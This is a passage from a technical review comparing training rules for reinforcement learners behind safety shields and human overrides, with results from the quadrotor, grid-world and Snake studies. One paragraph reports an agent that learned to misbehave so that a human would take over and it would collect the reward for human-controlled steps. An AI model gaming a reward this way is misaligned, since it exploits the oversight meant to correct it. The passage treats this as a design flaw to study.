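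A penalty can also lose its effect on a neural network, because an agent that avoids blocked actions stops collecting examples of them. After the agent had mastered Pong with the classifier in place, its probability of choosing a disastrous action still moved between one in a billion and 0.3, and it attempted 0.012 such actions per episode. When Saunders and colleagues had the agent always pick its most probable action, it attempted 0.079 per episode with learning on and none with learning off. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned about rare events while it trains on common ones.

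### Constant, distance-based and replacement penalties

Designers use three main forms of penalty:

| Form | Reward credited to the rejected action | Breaks the tie if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | r − p | p > 0 | Charges as much for a slight correction as for a large one |
| Distance-based | r − w · dist(a, ã) | w > 0 | Needs a meaningful distance and is weak near the boundary |
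| Replacement | r′ instead of r | r′ < r | Must be lower than any reward the substitute can earn |

The last row is stricter than the rule in Alshiekh and colleagues, who only require the punishment r′ to be negative. In the water tank, keeping the valve closed earned −2 and led to a state worth −8. A punishment of −1 for proposing to open the valve gives a target of −1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −8.2, compared with −9.2 for keeping it closed, so the punished action looks better than its substitute.

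Constant and distance-based penalties differ most when the best safe action lies on the boundary. Suppose a policy draws its torque from a normal distribution with a mean of 1, which is the limit, and a standard deviation of 0.2. Half its proposals exceed the limit, so a constant penalty of p averages 0.5p per step, while a penalty of w times the squared distance averages only 0.02w. The constant penalty therefore pushes the policy away from the boundary more strongly, even if this lowers the reward.

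However, discrete actions such as "open" and "closed" have no useful distance between them. For actions with several components, the designer has to decide how a unit of steering compares with a unit of braking. If the shield substitutes a random safe action, the distance also depends on which action it draws. Distance-based penalties therefore work best with projection, where they also provide the gradient signal described in the previous section.

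Either form also penalizes the learner for later overrides. Markgraf and colleagues show that this steers the policy away from actions that often trigger the shield.

Choosing the size of the penalty can be difficult. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on a task in which a simulated robot has to find the right button among moving obstacles while a shield brakes it when necessary. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the learner put avoiding interventions above everything else. They conclude that fixed penalties often either fail to reduce interventions or greatly reduce performance.

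This task breaks both assumptions of the proof. The shield can start braking partway through one of the learner's actions, which the learner can't do. The shield also has the exact positions of the obstacles, while the learner has only distance readings from a simulated laser scanner. Some of the lost reward may therefore be unavoidable for a learner that avoids interventions, rather than a result of failed training.

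Thumm and colleagues also tried constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer chooses a limit on the number of interventions instead of choosing p. The algorithm adjusts the penalty for each intervention during training to stay below that limit. The results were mixed. In a simulation of a robot arm working near a human, even exhaustive tuning didn't produce a learner that both performed well and needed fewer interventions.

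A learner can use the size of the correction without any change to the reward. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains policies to imitate executed safe actions and gives corrected steps more weight. Before normalisation, the weight of a step contains the factor

1 + 5 × min(‖ã − a‖ / u_max, 1),

where u_max is the scale for a full-size correction. Such a correction counts six times as much as an uncorrected step with the same advantage. Because the policy only ever imitates safe actions, a badly chosen weight changes which safe actions it prefers, not whether its targets are safe. A separate loss penalises actions of the policy that violate the constraints.

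### Updating both actions

Because the penalty rule doesn't update the substitute, it can slow learning if the shield knows a good action that the learner has not yet tried. Suppose Detour is now one of the learner's own options, all estimates start at zero, and each update replaces the old estimate completely. The learner proposes Cross, and an expert substitutes Detour, which pays 4. With p = 1, the estimates after this one step are:

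| Rule | Cross | Detour | Next greedy proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 3 | 0 | Cross |
| Executed-action | 0 | 4 | Detour |
| Both-actions | 3 | 4 | Detour |

Under the penalty rule, the learner keeps proposing Cross until it happens to explore Detour. Under the both-actions rule, it ranks the two actions correctly at once. The executed-action rule also achieves this here, but only because the starting value of Cross was low.

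With a fixed shield and a table of values, the both-actions rule converges to the same values as the penalty rule. Both tuples are accurate samples of the shielded process, because proposing Detour directly would have had the same result without the penalty. For a policy-gradient method, adding the executed action's score without a correction brings back the bias of the executed-action rule.

### What human-override methods store

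Saunders and colleagues' method uses the penalty rule. When the human blocks an action, the environment receives a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. The method records both actions to train the classifier that later imitates the human, not to give the agent an extra update. In Road Runner, the agent receives the penalty and has to choose again until it picks an action the classifier allows, so the method doesn't choose a substitute.

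Proxy value propagation does use both actions. It comes from Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, and needs no reward from the environment. While the learner acts alone, it stores the state, its action and the next state in one buffer. When a human takes over, a second buffer receives the state, the learner's proposal a_n, the human's action a_h and the next state. Only the human's action reaches the environment. Training on the second buffer minimises

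(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²,

which pulls the value of the human's action towards +1 and that of the rejected action towards −1. An ordinary bootstrapped update with zero reward then spreads these values to earlier states, using the executed actions from both buffers.

The numbers +1 and −1 are targets for values, not rewards, so the rejected action needs no next state. Peng and colleagues explain that they couldn't give this action a reward of −1 and bootstrap as usual, because the state it would have led to is unknown. This reasoning applies to the underlying process. In the shielded process, the state that followed the human's action is also the correct next state for the rejected proposal, and the both-actions rule uses it.

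Their other objection applies to both processes. In a preliminary experiment, every step under human control earned +1, and the policy learned nothing useful because the learner could collect the reward by misbehaving until the human took over. This reward also makes the executed-action tuple misleading, because the tuple credits the human's action with +1 even though the learner would receive nothing for choosing the same action itself.

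The expanded loss is Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2 + 2[Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)]. Minimising the last term alone would let the gap between the two Q-values grow without limit, but the squared terms keep both values bounded. In a simulated driving task, the full method reached its destination in 73 per cent of tests, compared with 27 per cent for a version without the squared terms.

In a second driving simulator, the full method succeeded in 86 per cent of tests after 40,000 training steps, about 14,600 of them under human control. Without the bootstrapped update, success fell to 22 per cent, so labelling the two actions was not enough. But none of the ablations in the main text removes only the rejected action's −1 label, so they don't show how much that label contributed. Peng and colleagues report no spread for the ablated versions, which suggests that each was run only once. They report that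 poor demonstrations damage learning, and the method assumes an attentive human who can demonstrate the task well.

Later methods differ in what they keep of the rejected action:

- *OHP-RL* (2026) stores the human's action as preferred and the learner's as rejected. Only the human's action enters the ordinary reinforcement learning update. The rejected one serves as a comparison when the actor learns which action to prefer.
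- *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) keeps a full transition for each action. A preview of the grid's voltages reveals which actions are unsafe, and the critic receives a more favourable signal for the human's correction.
- *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) stores one action per step and a flag for whether a human chose it. With this record alone, a learner couldn't apply the both-actions rule later.
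- *BEE* (2026) stores the correction as the executed action and also models how humans would correct a given proposal. Where their corrections agree, the model constrains the policy tightly, and where they vary, it leaves more freedom.

Overrides become rare as the learner improves, so several methods sample them more often than they occur. Proxy value propagation, *BEE* and *Res-HIL* (2026) draw half of each training batch from a buffer of human data. Peng and colleagues introduced this even split because their driving policy sometimes forgot how to accelerate from a standstill, which makes up only a small part of the data. The split also counters the kind of forgetting seen in Pong, provided the buffer contains the rejected actions as well as the corrections.

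### Mistakes before the override

Humans usually intervene late, and not always because of danger. Peng and colleagues note that humans may also intervene because the learner is ineffective, and the model of human behaviour in *Q-OIL* (2026) includes the learner's recent progress. Penalising every override therefore also penalises safe actions that a human found too slow.

The more serious mistake may have happened several steps before the override. Suppose a robot arm drifts off course, a human corrects it two steps later, and the task succeeds. *ReF-HIL* (2026) points out that success after a human's recovery can raise the estimated value of the earlier mistakes. A penalty at the override doesn't necessarily help. Under the both-actions rule with Q-learning, the target for the previous step uses the best action in the state where the human intervened. That action is now the human's, so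 the penalty doesn't lower the estimated value of the drift. Sarsa on proposed actions would pass the penalty back, but it would also pass back the negative effects of exploration described above.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF gives a negative reward when an intervention begins and trains off-policy, so the human's corrections don't have to be nearly optimal. PACT, according to *ReF-HIL*, uses successful demonstrations to find earlier stretches of poor behaviour, compares the critic's estimates for the human's and the policy's actions there, and lowers the value targets. *ReF-HIL* adds a separate reference value learned from successful human experience, because the critic can undervalue the human's actions even when it ranks them correctly.

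## Which training rule has done best, with the shield on and with it removed?

With the shield on, the penalty rule did best in a 2022 benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, who ran all four rules on the same tasks. But in another 2022 study, on the game Snake, most policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one, even when the learner received negative rewards for blocked actions.

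### Four rules on a simulated quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues used two simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor in place despite random disturbances. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, so six numbers describe its state and two describe an action. They trained TD3, SAC, DQN (a deep version of Q-learning) and two versions of PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions. They trained each configuration ten times, for 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

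For each task, they computed a set of states in which a controller can keep the system despite the worst disturbance. An action passes the check if every state that could follow it lies in this set. All the shields used the same set, so their safety checks were equally good. When a proposal failed the check, the shield executed a random safe action, handed over to a failsafe controller or projected the proposal to the nearest safe action. They didn't combine the failsafe controller with the executed-action and both-actions rules, because it may choose an action that the discrete learners don't have.

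Averaged over the five algorithms, the penalty rule led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions on the quadrotor, whether the shield used random replacement or projection. The reward in this comparison excludes the penalties. The executed-action and both-actions rules seemed to help with projection but lowered the reward with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues base their comparison mainly on the quadrotor because the pendulum showed smaller differences.

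These averages combine algorithms with very different results. The table gives the average reward in 30 quadrotor episodes after training, with the shield still on. The percentage is the share of steps in which the shield changed the action.

| Algorithm and correction | Proposed-action | Penalty | Executed-action | Both-actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO continuous, replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
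| PPO continuous, projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.44 (68%) | −0.39 (57%) |
| PPO discrete, replacement | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| PPO discrete, projection | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.35 (16%) |
| TD3, replacement | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| TD3, projection | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.21 (28%) |
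| DQN, replacement | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.07 (0%) |
| DQN, projection | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| SAC, replacement | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |
| SAC, projection | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.20 (49%) |

The published reward formula for the quadrotor gives only positive numbers, so these results must use a different scale. Scores closer to zero appear to be better, because unshielded learners that broke the safety limits about 95 per cent of the time scored around −0.9.

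### Most of the difference comes from PPO

The penalty rule earned the highest reward outright in three of the ten rows, all for PPO. It tied for the highest in another three, and another rule beat it in the remaining four. Even its gains with PPO are uncertain, because the standard deviations there are mostly about 0.1, as large as the gains. It was more consistent on interventions, where it had the lowest rate or tied for the lowest in every row except TD3 with replacement.

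The executed-action rule clearly harmed PPO. All four PPO rows ended with a reward between −0.42 and −0.44, and the shield changed 68 to 86 per cent of the quadrotor's actions. With TD3, DQN and SAC, the same rule never scored more than 0.02 below the proposed-action rule, and with projection it always scored slightly higher.

The penalty rule and the both-actions rule differ only in the extra update on the executed action, so comparing them shows the harm more directly. This update changed the reward by at most 0.01 for TD3, DQN and SAC, but lowered it by 0.06 to 0.27 for PPO.

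These figures cast doubt on the claim that the executed-action rule helps with projection. Averaged over all five algorithms after training with projection, it scored −0.27, while the proposed-action and both-actions rules each scored −0.24. The claim is based on rewards during training, and a rule may speed up learning without improving the final policy. The claim does hold after training if PPO is left out, with averages over TD3, DQN and SAC of −0.18 for the proposed-action rule and −0.15 for each of the other three rules.

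Krasowski and colleagues attribute the pattern to PPO being on-policy. They suggest that training on executed actions does more harm with replacement than with projection because replacement changes the action more, which makes the executed action less likely under the policy. The results for discrete PPO fit this explanation, since it lost 0.29 with replacement and 0.10 with projection when training switched from proposed to executed actions. But continuous PPO lost less with replacement (0.04) than with projection (0.13), which the explanation does not predict.

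PPO is also the only algorithm in the benchmark that uses the score, so the results can't separate the effect of on-policy learning from that of the biased score and probability ratio described earlier. In theory, the bias is the more likely explanation, because Virtual Sarsa and a policy gradient computed from the combined probability of policy and shield are both on-policy and still learn correctly from executed actions. Adding either method to the benchmark would help settle the question.

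The penalty also seems to help when the shield uses a failsafe controller. When discrete PPO was trained on proposed actions without a penalty, this controller took over on 41 per cent of steps, compared with 2 per cent when the shield substituted random safe actions. Adding a penalty cut the failsafe controller's interventions to 1 per cent and raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.19. For SAC, it cut interventions from 17 to 4 per cent and raised the reward from −0.21 to −0.17. These results fit the earlier argument that a learner has little reason to avoid overrides if the shield's substitute is about as good as its own best action. For continuous PPO, the penalty cut interventions from 27 to 8 per cent, but the reward fell slightly, from −0.27 to −0.31.

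Krasowski and colleagues also observed that projection often moved the quadrotor to a state with few safe actions, a problem that no training rule removes. A few unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost no safe actions, which made the next proposal more likely to need correction. This may help explain why SAC needed corrections in about half its steps with projection, whichever training rule it used, but in only 5 per cent with replacement.

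### A grid world where the penalty did not help

Alshiekh and colleagues got a different result in 2017. They used tabular Q-learning to train a robot to visit coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order, and rewarded it only for completing the sequence. In one 15-by-9 grid, an opponent circled the centre. The shield stopped the robot from hitting the opponent or a wall.

The learners using this shield submitted either one action or a ranked list of three, and some were punished for rejected actions. Only the learner that submitted three actions and received no punishment found the shortest path. Punishment can't fully explain the longer paths the others found, because learners that submitted one action and received no punishment also missed the shortest path.

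A longer list gives the learner more updates per step and lets the shield execute the learner's second or third choice instead of its own substitute. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

In another grid, with 9 by 9 cells, the robot also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Here a shielded learner with a list of three actions and a punishment reached the highest reward. An ordinary unshielded learner also reached it, but learned more slowly and broke the safety rules along the way. An unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions did not reach it. This suggests that a large penalty can do more harm when it replaces the shield than when it supplements it.

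These grid worlds don't test the executed-action rule, because every shielded learner also updated the actions that the shield rejected. They compare only the two versions of the both-actions rule described earlier, with and without a punishment. Alshiekh and colleagues don't report how many runs the curves represent, so random variation could account for some of the differences.

Their other experiments compare learning with and without a shield, rather than different training rules:

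- A simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block. With a shield and no punishment, a deep Q-learning agent learned faster than without a shield and never crashed. The unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before it ran out of oxygen. The shield also stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen but no rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same.
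- The water tank test described earlier belongs here too, and the paper doesn't state how its shielded learners credited rejected actions.

### Why the two studies disagree on penalties

The two studies disagree less when similar algorithms are compared. In the benchmark, DQN with random replacement is closest to tabular Q-learning behind a post-posed shield. In that setting, the penalty rule scored −0.06 and the proposed-action rule −0.05. Neither study therefore shows a benefit from penalties for Q-learning with replacement. The benchmark's clear gains from penalties came with PPO, and with DQN when the shield projected its actions.

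The tasks also differ in how far the goal is from danger. The quadrotor gets the most reward by hovering at a target well inside the safe set, so a penalty that keeps it away from the boundary also pushes it towards the goal. Krasowski and colleagues found that low intervention rates often came with high rewards. In a grid world, the shortest route may run along a wall or pass close to the opponent. A learner penalised there may settle on a longer route before it has explored the short one properly.

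Later results support the idea that the task matters. In 2025 tests by Markgraf and colleagues, the reward penalty helped TD3 on the quadrotor and navigation tasks but lowered its return on the other two.

The penalty shouldn't prevent Q-learning from finding the best path in the long run if the shield is fixed and the learner observes everything that determines the shield's decisions. The grid-world result must therefore come from limited training or from a condition that the experiment didn't meet. For example, the learner's state may have left out the opponent's position, in which case penalties would also lower the value of moves that are often harmless, as in the water tank. Alshiekh and colleagues don't confirm that the learner observed this position.

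### What intervention rates predict about removal

Krasowski and colleagues tested their shielded policies only with the shield on, so none violated the safety limits. Their intervention rates still give some idea of what would happen without it, because an episode in which the shield changes no actions would be the same if the shield were removed. Discrete PPO trained with a penalty and random replacement had an intervention rate of 0 per cent after rounding, as did DQN under most rules. The shield corrected most of the actions chosen by PPO trained on executed actions, and those corrections would be lost without it.

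A low correction rate doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe without the shield, because a single wrong action can cause a crash. A rate of one correction in 1,000 actions rounds to zero per cent, but if each corrected action would have caused a crash, the unshielded policy would crash in about 18 per cent of 200-step episodes, assuming that the errors are independent. A high rate doesn't prove that the policy is dangerous either, because a cautious shield may reject many harmless actions.

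In the benchmark, discrete PPO also learned to avoid violations without a shield. It had none in the final test and scored −0.11, the same as the best shielded PPO, but it had to break the safety limits during training to learn this. Unshielded TD3, SAC and continuous PPO didn't learn to avoid violations.

### Snake without the shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested removing the shield more directly, using a two-player version of Snake. A deep Q-learning agent controls one snake and must avoid hitting the other. The agent decides only at certain points on the board. While its snake travels to the next decision point, the shield calculates the risk of each move available there, accounting for everything the other snake might do in the meantime.

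For each move, the shield calculates the lowest possible probability of breaking the safety rule within the next k steps. It blocks the move if this probability is too far above that of the safest available move, so at least one move always remains open, even if every move is dangerous. The shield is less strict than the one in the quadrotor benchmark because it can allow dangerous moves in this way and looks only k steps ahead.

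A standard shield of this kind is a mask, so the agent never receives the negative reward for the collision a blocked move would have caused. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an unsafe move can then look like a safe alternative and end up in the final policy, as the blocked crossing could in the earlier example.

They therefore designed an informed shield, which also updates the agent's value estimates with a negative reward for every move it blocks, including moves the agent would not have chosen. This gives the agent more information than the penalty rule behind a post-posed shield, where it learns about an unsafe action only by proposing it. They tested the informed shield with several thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

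Könighofer and colleagues found that shielded agents did better than unshielded ones during training in every experiment. In most experiments, however, the final policies from shielded training behaved less safely than those from unshielded training. This was true of informed shields as well as ordinary ones, so the negative rewards were not enough to make the shield unnecessary. The researchers conclude that a shielded learner also needs its shield after training.

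Several things could explain why the informed shields failed. The shield keeps the snake out of the worst positions, so the agent gets little practice escaping them. Once the shield is gone, one poor move can lead to a position the agent has never seen, where its neural network has to extrapolate. An agent trained without a shield has been in many such positions and has seen which moves led to a collision. An agent can also forget rare penalties, as Saunders and colleagues found in Pong.

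The thresholds may add to the problem. The shield may block a move with a 20 per cent risk of collision where another move is perfectly safe, but allow it where every other move is at least as risky. In the second case, the agent receives no penalty for the move and has no reason to avoid the position unless it sometimes collides there. A penalty for blocked moves teaches the agent to choose well in its current position, but not necessarily to avoid dangerous positions.

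The comparison with unshielded training also depends on the reward. Könighofer and colleagues note that an agent can learn a safe policy only if the reward covers all the relevant safety rules. In Snake, an unshielded agent receives a negative reward when it makes a fatal move. In the crossing example, the reward ignores the danger, so an unshielded agent would learn to cross, whereas a shielded agent with a penalty would learn to wait. The Snake result therefore doesn't mean that shielded training generally leads to less safe policies.

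### Adding a shield after training

A designer can also train without a shield and add one at deployment, at the risk of poor performance. According to Jin and colleagues, retraining with the shield on could require many new episodes, so their method relearns only the values of nearby states, in simulation.

They argue that these local values converge to those of the shielded process if the environment model is complete, the simulation looks far enough ahead to cover every reachable state, and the environment doesn't change. A shorter horizon saves computation but can make the agent favour short-term gains. In their grid worlds, even short horizons were sometimes enough to find the best path. In effect, the method applies the proposed-action rule after training instead of during it.

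### Few experiments change only the rule

The quadrotor benchmark is the cleanest of these comparisons because each row keeps the task, algorithm and shield the same while the rule changes. But the shield needs an explicit description of the safe set, in a form that Krasowski and colleagues say takes too much computation for systems with many more dimensions. It also needs known limits on the disturbances. On a real robot, a shield is likely to be more cautious or less accurate, which would change how often the learner is penalized for a safe action. Both tasks also reward the learner for staying close to one state, so they don't test a penalty where the best route runs along the edge of the safe set.

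Other experiments changed several things at once. Markgraf and colleagues switched between proposed and executed actions while also changing how the gradient reached the actor. Alshiekh and colleagues varied the number of proposals along with the number of updates. In the Snake study, the shield removed blocked moves in advance, so the agent never proposed a move that needed correcting. Its results are more useful for understanding penalties in general than for deciding whether to train on proposed or executed actions.

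A more direct test would be to train learners under each of the four rules, freeze their policies, and run every policy from the same starting states with the shield on and off. The test would need to count violations as well as rewards, because an unshielded policy can get more reward by taking risks. It should also include some starting states close to danger. Otherwise, a policy that only avoids those states could look as safe as one that can escape them.
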